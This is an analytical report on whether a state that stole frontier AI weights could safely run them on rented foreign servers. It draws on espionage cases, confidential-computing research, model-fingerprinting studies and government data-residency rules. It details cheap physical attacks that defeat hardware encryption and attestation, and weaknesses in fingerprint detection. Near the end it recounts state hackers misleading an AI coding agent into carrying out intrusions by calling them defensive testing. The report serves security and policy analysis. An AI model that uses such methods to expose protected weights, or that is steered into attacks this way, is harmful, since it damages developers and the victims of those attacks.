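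Turla also spent two years inside the servers of a Pakistan-based espionage group. US authorities attribute Turla, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Lumen found that Turla had entered 33 of the group's servers, the first in December 2022. Many were virtual private servers rented from hosting companies. According to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), Turla installed its software on rented servers that held data the group had stolen from Indian military and defence-related institutions.

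Microsoft and Lumen used separate data, and Lumen's records of network connections support Microsoft's findings about the software. Neither company knows for certain how the Russians first got in. Microsoft counts at least six other groups whose tools or servers Secret Blizzard used over seven years, so this was a regular method. Their evidence is of spying on rented servers in general, which are much cheaper and more common than servers with AI chips. A thief might also guard a stolen frontier model more carefully than the Pakistan-based group guarded its files.

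The Russians were also selective. Lumen saw them connect to only seven of the servers that the group used for one of its spying programs against India, although more were available. In Afghanistan, their software stayed in contact with some government networks for only a week and others for months. An intruder that finds a stolen model would similarly have to decide whether to keep watching or take the file and leave.

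Lumen reports that in April 2023 the Russians moved from the rented servers into the workstations of the group's staff in Pakistan. On 4 May, one Pakistani internet address connected to one of the group's servers for more than four hours, and during part of that time it was also in contact with a Russian-controlled server. Lumen suspects that the Russians exploited the trusted connection between the server and the people who managed it. A foreign server can therefore make a thief's systems at home less secure, and the comparison between *p* and *q* should count any added risk of a breach there as a disadvantage of renting.

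Intruders can also make their actions look like their host's. Secret Blizzard used the group's existing access to put its own software into Afghan government networks, and Lumen notes that this shifts blame if anyone finds the intrusion. An intruder on a thief's server could likewise launch attacks from it, which investigators would trace to the front company that rented the machine. The intruder could also change the model's answers or swap the weights for another version, and the thief's analysts might not notice. No public case involves such tampering with a spy service's model.

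### What a thief loses when someone copies the weights

If someone copies the stolen weights, the thief loses nothing directly because its own file still works, and any further loss depends on who took the copy. The victim state already has the model through its own company, so it gains proof of the theft and a view of the prompts, while the thief keeps its advantage over other countries. A third state gains the same abilities as the thief without announcing it. A criminal might sell or publish the file, in which case the thief loses its advantage over everyone and the developer will probably learn of the theft.

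An intruder can steal the prompts with much less risk of detection than the weights. If a hundred analysts each exchange 50,000 words a day with the model, they produce about 30 megabytes of text a day, at roughly six bytes per word. A 1,000 GB model is as large as about 90 years of this text. An intruder could smuggle the text out unnoticed, but transferring the whole model could show up in the operator's network records. Someone with physical access, such as an employee of the operator, could copy the disk and avoid the network. Re-theft of the weights is therefore probably less common than spying on the prompts, and more likely to involve an insider.

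Buckeye, a hacking group that others have linked to China, may have copied a secret NSA-linked backdoor without a break-in. In May 2019 Symantec reported that Buckeye had been using a version of the backdoor since at least March 2016, more than a year before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the original. Symantec inferred from the tool's design and the timing that Buckeye had most likely rebuilt it from network traffic captured during an attack by NSA-linked hackers.

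A hosted model is less exposed to capture than a hacking tool. A hacker has to send the tool to the target's computer, where the target can capture it, but a model's weights stay on the server when it helps with an attack. The nearest equivalent to capturing the tool would be distillation, or training another model on intercepted answers. The Chinese firms that US agencies accused of distillation in September used millions of requests. A hundred analysts would take months to produce that many, but mass use would produce them quickly.

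Other states can also get something similar by waiting. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. The gap depends on the test, and it may widen if Chinese developers release models more slowly under the new US rule. If *T* is the number of months before an equivalent open model appears, and a rival copies the weights after *t* months, the thief loses

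(*T* − *t*) / *T*

of its period of exclusivity. With *T* at six months and re-theft after two, it loses two thirds. If re-theft is equally likely at any time, the average loss is half. A 10% chance of re-theft would then cost the thief about 5% of whatever exclusivity is worth to it, which is modest compared with the possible loss of its sources and methods.

*T* is longer for a model that its developer has not released. If the company uses it internally for six months before release and open models take six more to catch up, *T* is twelve months, and a thief has twice as much time to lose as with a released model. Rivals can also pay to use a released model, although they have to accept the developer's restrictions and let it see their prompts.

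A short gap between the stolen model and downloadable ones also reduces the gain from running the stolen model abroad. A state that can download a nearly equivalent model within months can run that one on a foreign server and risk exposing only its prompts. Re-theft is therefore a strong argument against renting foreign servers, but mainly for thieves whose model is far ahead of any available for download.

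### How much safer is home?

Operating from home does not rule out this kind of access, which is the main objection to treating these cases as an argument against renting servers abroad. In the best-known counterexample, the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur reported in January 2018 that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had entered the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, in the summer of 2014. The group worked in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. The Dutch also took over a security camera in the corridor outside to see who came and went, and they watched the group attack the US State Department later that year. The reporters relied on anonymous American and Dutch sources, and the Dutch government did not confirm the story. The account is detailed and many specialists accept it, but outsiders have seen no documents.

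China says the NSA has done the same there. In September 2022 Chinese investigators accused it of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused it of a long campaign against the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. These claims are weakly supported, because China has a political interest in making them and outsiders cannot check most of the technical evidence.

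Leaked American documents make Beijing's accusations plausible. The Washington Times (2021) cites one that describes NSA spying on Huawei to learn about its links to the Chinese military and the Communist Party. Common Dreams (2015) quotes a press report, based partly on officials' accounts, that the NSA had placed malware to track many of the computers and networks used by North Korea's hackers. The accusations also matter even if they are false, because if Chinese officials think the NSA is already inside their networks, they will see less additional danger in running a stolen model in Malaysia.

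But these cases concern networks that people used for ordinary work and that had some connection to the outside. A state holding stolen weights at home can also put two servers in a guarded building with no internet link and have the analysts come to them. A thief cannot do this with a rented server in another country, because it has to reach the server over a network. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu list several advanced spying tools that can spread to unconnected computers through removable drives, but isolation still forces an attacker to work much harder for each piece of data and makes it very difficult to read prompts live.

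The extra risk therefore depends on how the thief would otherwise have used the model. Suppose that the yearly chance of covert access is 5% for an isolated site at home, 25% for a connected one and 40% for a rented server abroad. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real chances. Renting abroad then adds 35 percentage points of risk compared with the isolated site, but only 15 compared with the connected one. A small team of analysts could work at an isolated site and has little to gain from foreign chips anyway. Running thousands of copies to attack live networks is the use that most needs foreign chips, but it requires connections wherever the chips are, so going abroad adds less risk.

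A breach abroad may also do more damage than the same breach at home. When the Chinese university and the Time Service Center suspected an intrusion, they could examine their own machines, and Chinese investigators could question the staff. A thief using a front company in Johor cannot ask the operator to inspect the hardware without drawing attention, and cannot rule out that the operator is the source of the leak. The formula in the opening section uses a single loss *L*ᵢ for home and abroad, but for covert access the loss abroad should probably be larger, because an intruder is likely to go unnoticed for longer.

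## Laboratory tests: can a renter hide the model, and can its owner recognise it?

A thief who rents a server cannot easily find out who else is reading its contents. Chip makers offer partial protection through confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted during processing. If this protection worked against everyone, covert access and re-theft would become much less likely, and a legal order or a seizure would yield less. The thief's risk would grow, however, if the developer could show that the model on a suspect server was its own. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on one machine at a time and with models far smaller than a thief would want.

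### What the hardware encrypts

With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the customer's share of the memory with keys that the operator's software never has. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for whole virtual machines (software computers that share one physical machine). An older Intel feature, SGX, protects individual programs.

Language models run mostly on AI chips, so Nvidia extended the protection to them, starting with the H100's generation. The processor and the AI chip set up shared keys and encrypt the data they exchange, and the chip blocks the host machine from reading a protected region of its memory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 as a hostile operator might. They tried to read about 4 million fields through which a host normally manages the chip. With the protection off, 7.94% of the fields returned a value,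 compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, when it was on. Nvidia does not publish what those fields do, so the researchers could not tell whether they reveal anything useful.

Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt their own memory. *CloakLM* describes the weights there as unencrypted but protected by access controls. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements, though no cloud company then offered the chips in protected mode. The answer may not matter much in practice, because this memory is in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues expect that anyone who tried to probe it would probably destroy the chip.

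The links between chips matter more, because a model with 1 trillion parameters doesn't fit on one chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes the direct links between H100s as unprotected, so their traffic has to take a slower route through the host. Blackwell chips encrypt the links. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 chips. Each chip had 183 GB of usable memory, for a total of 1,464 GB, which is enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Well-configured inference ran 1% to 3% slower with the protection on, although standard software settings could reduce performance by 30% to 40%.

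At $5 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $350,000 a year, so a 3% slowdown wastes about $10,500. That is too little to make a state give up the protection. But Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they tested only its speed, not whether it keeps an attacker out.

### How a renter checks a machine it cannot see

Before it sends the weights, the renter needs to know that the protection is on, which it usually checks by remote attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the loaded software, a short code that changes if the software does. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified and that should never leave the processor. The renter checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and only then sends the key that unlocks the weights. Nvidia's chips sign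 a similar report with a key derived from a secret that the factory fuses into each chip.

A valid report therefore shows that genuine hardware started a particular piece of software. It does not show that the software is free of bugs, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system. It also does not show where the machine is or who owns it.

Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's procedure for checking a chip contacts the company's online services to find out whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and one of those certificates is unique to the chip. A thief who followed the standard procedure would probably give Nvidia, an American company, a record of which chip was checked and from what internet address. Nvidia would not learn what the chip was running.

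### What the operator can still observe

The operator still has the contract and payment records, and can see how many chips the customer uses, when they are busy, how much data goes in and out, and how much power the machines draw. Asad and Grunseid found that energy use is about the same or slightly lower with the protection on. Gu and colleagues could also follow some of the chip's activity from outside, because the H100 encrypts the contents of its management commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable. The protection also doesn't stop anyone who controls the host from shutting the service down.

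Cloud companies typically already collect high-level data on customers' workloads, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) suggests how much they could infer. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, such as temperature and power. A classifier built from 1,404 test runs was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training a model, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads as training.

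An operator may lose those readings when a customer's protected virtual machine controls the chip, but it can still measure the current in the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe around the cable of a single H200. They recorded five-second samples from 17 open models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and from 25 kinds of computing unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. It also caught most attempts to disguise training as inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a whole site's electricity use, though only with simulated data.

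These methods are meant to support proposals to regulate the training of large models, so they are designed to detect training. A thief with finished weights needs only inference, which many of the operator's other customers also run, so its server would look ordinary. The methods could detect a thief retraining the model to change its behaviour, but honest customers adapt models too.

Identifying the model from outside is harder, though researchers have made some progress. Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered a model's architecture from the radio emissions of the chip running it, from several metres away and through a wall. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports up to 97.6% accuracy for the layer structure. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues detected leakage through glass 100 cm from a chip, but their work on language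 model weights at that distance was only exploratory. *NetEcho* (2025) cites an experiment on network traffic in which the pauses between tokens were enough to tell one model from another, even though encryption hid the text.

A developer could give its own government reference recordings of its model's architecture and timing to compare with such measurements. Nobody seems to have tried this with a frontier model spread over eight chips, in a hall where hundreds of other machines emit similar signals. For now, the comparison could at best help an intelligence service choose between servers it already suspected.

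### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 two academic groups published three attacks on Intel's and AMD's protections. All three require placing a small device between the processor and its memory, so the attacker must be able to open the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that all three work because server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, which lets an observer learn from the repetition.

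Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects all systems with DDR4, the older type of server memory. WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand electronics worth less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. It extracted a machine's attestation key in 45 minutes (SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*).

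*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extended the work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000.

| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Data from protected memory, and on SGX the ability to change it |
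| WireTap | under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside a protected AMD virtual machine |

TEE.fail matters most for a rented model. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, and could then sign false reports for hardware with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check with a report from a chip in a different computer, while their own AI workload ran unprotected. A thief would have only such a report to rely on, so an operator who used these attacks could receive the key to the weights and read everything that followed.

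The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel called Battering RAM and WireTap outside the scope of its memory encryption and declined to add them to the public list of vulnerabilities. It said that an optional setting on some newer processors provides some protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and that customers should understand how well the machines they trust are guarded. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for DDR5 systems and lists the Xeon 6 line, which Asad and Grunseid's test server used, among those affected. AMD doesn't plan to fix TEE.fail either (SC Media).

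### Why control of the building matters

*AMD SEV-SNP* explains that AMD assumes the company hosting a machine may misuse its software but will not physically attack the hardware. In a commercial cloud, the same company usually controls both. The assumption is reasonable for a bank, since a cloud company that wired probes into its customers' servers would ruin itself if anyone found out. It is much weaker for a thief, because the victim state might persuade or pay the operator, or secretly own it, and the host government can send its own technicians.

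The researchers worked on machines they could open and control at leisure, and none of them broke into a commercial data center or copied a language model's weights from an AI chip. But the equipment is cheap, so the main obstacles are skill and time alone with the right server. A remote hacker has no access to the hardware, and a curious employee probably lacks the skill. Confidential computing therefore gives a thief real protection against both, and against an operator that would obey a court order but doesn't know how to attack its own machines.

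Confidential computing gives far less protection against an intelligence service that works with the operator or the host government. That exposure also separates a foreign server from a domestic one, because at home the thief controls the building and the same attack would need an insider or a burglary. In the formula for when renting is worthwhile, confidential computing lowers *p* for covert access and re-theft, but not to *q*.

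### Repairs and new attacks in 2026

A full repair would require new memory encryption in the processor. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it cannot fix existing processors with an update, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Engineers have instead worked on proving which organisation holds a machine. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, an owner signs a certificate naming the individual processor, and AMD has a comparable scheme for registered cloud companies. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works with processors from several manufacturers and adds about 5 milliseconds to each check. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members may witness a machine in person for the register. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove which data centre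 a protected machine runs in.

These methods help customers who trust a well-known cloud company and fear an impostor. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can open the trusted organisation's own machines. A thief would fear the well-known company itself, because it is the most likely to receive an order from the victim state. An obscure operator could sign the same kind of certificate, but it would reassure the thief only as far as the thief already trusted that operator.

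An attacker does not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root secret, from which the attestation keys derive. Milan is an older generation, but a thief that uses whatever servers it can get may end up with one.

Stronger protection would also help the rightful owners of models. The experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures because it could protect weights while a developer uses them. Any fix that stops a cloud provider from copying a developer's model would also stop a provider from copying a stolen model that a thief runs on rented servers.

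### How a developer recognises its own model

Researchers judge a model fingerprint by its detection rate (the share of copied models it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of unrelated models it flags). They also check whether it survives fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, since a thief may adapt the model.

One way for a developer to fingerprint a model is to train it to answer certain secret prompts in a way that no other model would. *iSeal* (2025) ties the response to a secret key, so an outsider cannot trigger it or claim the model by guessing. In a comparison using 100 samples, it separated models with the fingerprint from the same models without it, and its detection rate was 100%.

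A fingerprint can also be a pattern that shows across many answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to write about a chosen subject with a characteristic pattern of meaning, so the developer needs no fixed trigger phrase. Detection succeeded in all 57 tests, which covered three models under 19 conditions each, including fine-tuning. On one model, the fingerprint survived fine-tuning on four datasets. Tests on three clean models produced no false positives.

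The 57 detections are impressive, but three clean models say little about false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged 63% of unrelated models would still pass three out of three about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ is roughly 0.05. The rate matters because very few servers would hold the stolen model. Suppose that a service could question the models on *N* servers, one of which held the stolen copy, with a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*. The chance that a flagged server is the right one would be about

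*d* / (*d* + (*N* − 1) × *f*)

If one server in 1,000 runs the stolen model, and a test always detects it but has a false alarm rate of 1%, a flagged server has a 9% chance of being the one with the stolen model. That chance rises to 91% if the false alarm rate is 0.01%. A developer can probably reach such a low rate with a long planted response, which an unrelated model would almost never produce by chance.

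Other tests need more access to the suspect model. *EverTracer* (2025) fine-tunes a model on chosen texts and later checks whether a suspect model shows signs of that training. The researchers made eight fingerprinted models from four base models. A test of this kind normally needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

*SELF* (2025) works on the weight file itself. Weights are arranged in large matrices, and SELF compares their singular values and eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches and turns its inputs. The method holds up under fine-tuning for a mathematical reason. If fine-tuning changes a matrix *A* by a small amount *E*, no singular value can move by more than the size of *E*:

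|σᵢ(*A* + *E*) − σᵢ(*A*)| ≤ ‖*E*‖

In tests on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, researchers could still recognise the copy after fine-tuning it so heavily that its performance dropped sharply. This would help investigators who seized a fine-tuned copy, because it would no longer match the developer's file in a simple number-by-number comparison.

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) independently examined several popular query-based methods and found weaknesses shared by whole families of them, so a determined thief could probably defeat some of these methods.

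### Who could run the test

A developer can query a rival's public chatbot, but if a stolen model answers only the thief's own analysts, the developer needs someone else to supply a sample.

| Test | Access needed | Who could supply it for a private server |
|---|---|---|
| Planted response, or a habit in the answers | Sending prompts and reading the answers | A service with the thief's login or control of the server |
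| Familiarity with planted texts | The same, usually with word probabilities | A service with control of the server |
| Comparison of weights | A readable copy of the file | Police after a seizure, a host that defeats the encryption, or a service with covert access |
| Emissions | An antenna within metres of the chip | The operator or the host government |

An intelligence service that only intercepts readable prompts and answers could still gather evidence about which model wrote the answers. The developer can feed an intercepted prompt to its own model, calculate how probable each token of the recorded answer was, and repeat this with other models. If each token is on average *r* times more probable under the developer's model than under the best alternative, an answer of *n* tokens favours the developer's model by a factor of *r*ⁿ. With an illustrative *r* of 1.05 and 200 tokens, the factor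 is about 17,000. The comparison gets weaker if the thief has fine-tuned the model or if part of the prompt is missing, but a hundred analysts would produce far more than 200 tokens a day to test.

The result might still not prove theft. *The Shape of Ownership* found that its fingerprint can pass to a model trained on the original's answers, even if the copier never used the secret test prompts. This helps developers fight distillation, but also makes it easier for a state accused of stealing the weights to claim that the model on the server is one of the many that Chinese firms have allegedly distilled. Only the weights could settle the matter, because a distilled model's weights differ from the original's.

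A thief could avoid most of these tests by keeping the model away from outsiders, but this rules out some of the uses that need foreign chips most, such as running thousands of copies that write to or talk with strangers. Developers have to plant a response in the weights before the theft, and they have good reason not to reveal whether they do. A thief who lets outsiders question its copy therefore can't rule out that one of them knows the secret prompt.

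## Government practice: what states keep at home and what they place abroad

No one has measured how often renting a foreign server exposes the customer's secrets. But governments must judge that risk whenever they decide where to keep their own sensitive data, and several publish their rules. These rules show which risks governments experienced in protecting secrets refuse to take, and what leads them to make exceptions.

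### American secrets on American soil

A US Defense Department procurement rule, *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, requires cloud companies to keep all government data within the 50 states, the District of Columbia or US outlying areas. The rule exempts data on the department's own premises. A designated official can also authorise a foreign location, with written notice to the contractor. The rule does not distinguish between secrets and ordinary administrative files.

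The exemption for the department's premises matters because the United States has military bases in many countries. A server on an American base in Germany is on foreign soil, but American troops guard it and a treaty limits what German police can do there. The department evidently cares about who controls a building as well as which country it is in. By contrast, a thief who rents servers from an operator in Johor controls little beyond its own software.

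Classified data comes under stricter conditions. The Defense Information Systems Agency's security guide, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), includes legal jurisdiction and location among its requirements for protecting data. Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's highest cloud level, covers information up to SECRET. According to *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a blog post by the cloud security assessor Coalfire, a provider needs dedicated infrastructure at every site that holds such data, so its service no longer counts as an ordinary commercial cloud.

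American agencies have been just as careful with AI models. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had built a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies that ran without an internet connection. Millions of people already used the public version, so the isolation mainly protected the agencies' questions. A thief's analysts would ask a stolen model equally sensitive questions, and protecting those prompts could be reason enough to keep the model at home.

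Some governments let foreign companies host their classified data, but only within their own borders. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Britain's intelligence agencies had chosen Amazon to host classified material, on condition that the data stayed in Britain. Australia signed a similar contract with Amazon in 2024 for its top secret data, which will be stored in Australian data centers. Both countries share intelligence closely with the United States, so an American order to Amazon worries them less than it would worry someone running a stolen model on Amazon's servers.

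### China's rules for state secrets

China revised its main secrecy law in 2024. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter vital to national security and interests that officials have identified by a legal procedure and that only a limited number of people may know. The categories include science and technology, and activities that safeguard state security. Officials assign one of three levels according to how much harm a leak would do.

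The law does not mention foreign servers, but several of its articles together come close to banning them. Article 31 forbids storing or processing state secrets on an unclassified system. Article 30 requires a classified system to meet state standards and pass an inspection before use, which a rented machine in Malaysia could hardly do. Article 28 forbids mailing or shipping media that hold secrets out of the country, and forbids carrying or passing them abroad without official approval.

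The revision also relaxed two prohibitions, according to the texts in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). The 2010 law banned sending state secrets over the internet and connecting classified computers to it. The 2024 law bans these only when the organisation has not taken effective protective measures that meet state standards. It still bans storing and processing secrets on unclassified systems, without this exception. The difference fits the technical evidence, since encryption protects a file on its way to a server much more reliably than it protects the file from someone who controls the server.

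Chinese rules also restrict government data that is not secret. In June 2015 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told Party and government departments to keep sensitive information inside China unless they had approval to send, process or store it abroad. According to USITO's *CAC Tightens Cybersecurity Management of Cloud Services for Party & Government Departments*, the most critical systems, those at level 4 or above in China's cybersecurity grading, should not use public clouds at all. Shanghai and Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, also restrict the shared government clouds that their own officials supervise. Shanghai's rules (2022) admit only unclassified systems at level 3 or below, and Baotou's (2025) admit only unclassified systems.

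In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China extended this approach to AI in its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued with the state planning commission. The guidelines instruct departments to keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models. They repeat an older slogan, "classified information shall not be put online", and warn that sensitive data can leak through aggregation, when someone combines many small pieces. Prompts carry the same risk, because months of questions to a model can reveal a project that no single question would.

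The guidelines are a reference for departments and lack the force of a statute. They also encourage officials to use internet computing for AI where no secrets are at risk, so Beijing has not told its officials to avoid rented machines altogether.

### Why Beijing wants to hold the weights

China publishes many of its best models, which seems at odds with such strict secrecy. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a debate about dividing models into tiers. Developers would publish basic models freely and submit frontier models for a security review, while the most sensitive models would be used only within China. In a version from Chen Bing of Nankai University, developers would in principle withhold core technology that bears on national security or share it only within a tightly controlled group.

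These proposals come from scholars, and state media have begun to explain them to the public. The debate is mostly about publication, but a rule confining a model to domestic use would presumably also keep it off foreign servers. The Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.AI). At those meetings, officials suggested using the National Security Law to punish anyone who leaks or steals AI technology. They had Chinese models in mind, but they would probably be careful with a stolen American model too.

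Cheung and Wang also explain what Chinese officials gain from having the weights. A department that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data out of the country, cannot inspect the model and can lose access at any time. With the weights, it can run the model offline and can test and adapt it on classified data. Stolen weights would offer the same advantages only at home, because on a rented foreign server the data would leave the country and the operator could cut off the service.

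The fear of losing access is realistic. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The paper concludes that most states could control inference, although most could not train a frontier model. It discusses lawful users, but a thief who took the weights to escape this dependence would become dependent again by renting servers abroad.

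### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia is the best-known example of a state that deliberately placed important data abroad. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its main databases in a data center there, including the population register, the land and business registers and the official gazette of laws. Estonia borders Russia and suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and it wanted the state to keep working even if it lost control of its territory.

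Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg gives the site much the same protection as an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and Luxembourg's courts and police may not search or seize the equipment or the data. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021.

The treaty removes most of the risk that the host will seize the data or compel access to it. It protects less against covert access, because Luxembourg's promise does not bind other countries' intelligence services. Estonia could accept the remaining risk partly because its laws and much of its land and business registers are already public, so a foreign service that got in would learn little from them. The population register is more sensitive, but Estonia had to weigh the risk of someone reading it against the risk of losing it.

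Saudi Arabia has proposed to offer such zones to many countries. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that describes three kinds of site. A foreign government could run a private hub for its own use, with immunities set out in an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A company could run an extended hub under the foreign state's law. In a virtual hub, an ordinary provider would host customers under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's court orders.

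The law was still a draft when the regulator closed its consultation in May 2025, and no government could rely on it until Saudi Arabia enacted it and signed an agreement. Even then, a thief's protection would depend on which of the three kinds of hub it used. A private hub would shield a foreign government from Saudi police, but a virtual hub under American law would let an American court order reach the server directly.

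### Ukraine's move in 2022

Ukraine moved its data abroad without any such treaty, because leaving it at home had become more dangerous. Ukrainian law required much government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the rules on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. In June, Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data center, and that Ukraine had moved its systems to public clouds elsewhere in Europe. Amazon reported the same month that it had helped move more than 10 petabytes of data from ministries, universities and companies, including property, tax and education records.

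Expressed in terms of the formula for when renting pays, *G* > Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *L*ᵢ, the invasion made one of the terms on the right strongly negative. Suppose that the yearly chance of losing the data to an attack was 20% at home and 1% abroad, and that the loss would have cost 100 units. Suppose also that moving abroad raised the chance of foreign spies reading the data from 10% to 20%, at a cost of 50 units. The right-hand side would be

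(0.01 − 0.20) × 100 + (0.20 − 0.10) × 50 = −19 + 5 = −14

The figures are invented, but they show why Ukraine would have benefited from the move even without gaining computing power. A thief at war, with its own data centers under attack, could face the same calculation, but it would have a harder time finding a host. Ukraine's hosts were governments and companies that wanted Ukraine to survive, and Ukrainian officials could ask them openly for help.

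### Why a thief cannot rely on immunity

A government that stole a model might hope to use similar legal protection without a special treaty. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassy buildings from search and makes an embassy's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". The government could argue that files on a rented server belong to its embassy's archives. But if a front company rented the server, police will treat it as that company's property until an embassy claims it.

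A claim of diplomatic protection made after a search has begun may also fail. In 2011 French police began seizing cars from a Paris mansion in a corruption case against the son of Equatorial Guinea's president. The country's embassy then told France that the building belonged to its diplomatic mission. France rejected this, and police searched the building. In 2020 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to seven, that the building had never acquired protected status, because France had objected promptly and on reasonable grounds.

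A government that claimed immunity for a server holding stolen weights would identify itself as the thief, which even a readable copy of the weights would not do. That exposure would be worse for the government than having its claim rejected. If it kept silent, the host could search the server like any other.

A more cautious state could declare the site in advance, as Estonia did, without disclosing what ran there. The host could not inspect the site, so immunity would protect even a stolen model from the host's police. This is the best case for the thief, but it has drawbacks. The victim state's hardest task is finding the right server among thousands, and declaring the site would show its intelligence services exactly where to look. A Chinese or Russian site with advanced chips would also attract close attention from American export officials.

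An ordinary embassy could not replace rented compute either. It could hold two servers, but a state that needs only two can run them at home. Ten thousand chips would need about 12.5 megawatts for the servers alone, so they would have to go in a data center.

Immunity can fail completely when a host government stops respecting it. Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 with the backing of Iran's leaders, pieced together shredded documents and published them. The United States later won its case at the International Court of Justice, but the ruling could not restore the documents' secrecy.

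### State hackers use rented servers all the time

Governments that guard their archives carefully are less protective of their hackers' equipment. In August 2025 the NSA, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries warned that Chinese hackers had broken into telecommunications companies around the world, using rented virtual servers and hijacked routers. The agencies linked the hackers to three Chinese companies that had supplied China's military and its Ministry of State Security. Russian and Pakistani hacking groups also rent servers, and police have seized many such machines without stopping the hackers for long.

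Hackers accept this exposure partly because they need machines in other countries to hide where their attacks come from. An attack launched directly from a military network in Beijing would immediately reveal who was responsible. The machines are also cheap to replace. A server that rents for a few hundred dollars a month is worth losing if it provides access to a telephone company's network.

One Chinese group went further and used an American company's model, which exposed its work to that company. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that two months earlier it had detected a campaign in which hackers used its coding agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, against about thirty organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the hackers falsely presented the work to the model as defensive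 security testing, then used it for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including searching for weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

The strongest evidence that a state's hackers will sometimes accept the exposure of their prompts is a case in which they sent their instructions to a company in the victim state, which could read them and eventually did. The hackers could have run a downloadable model on their own machines, but apparently considered the American model worth the risk.

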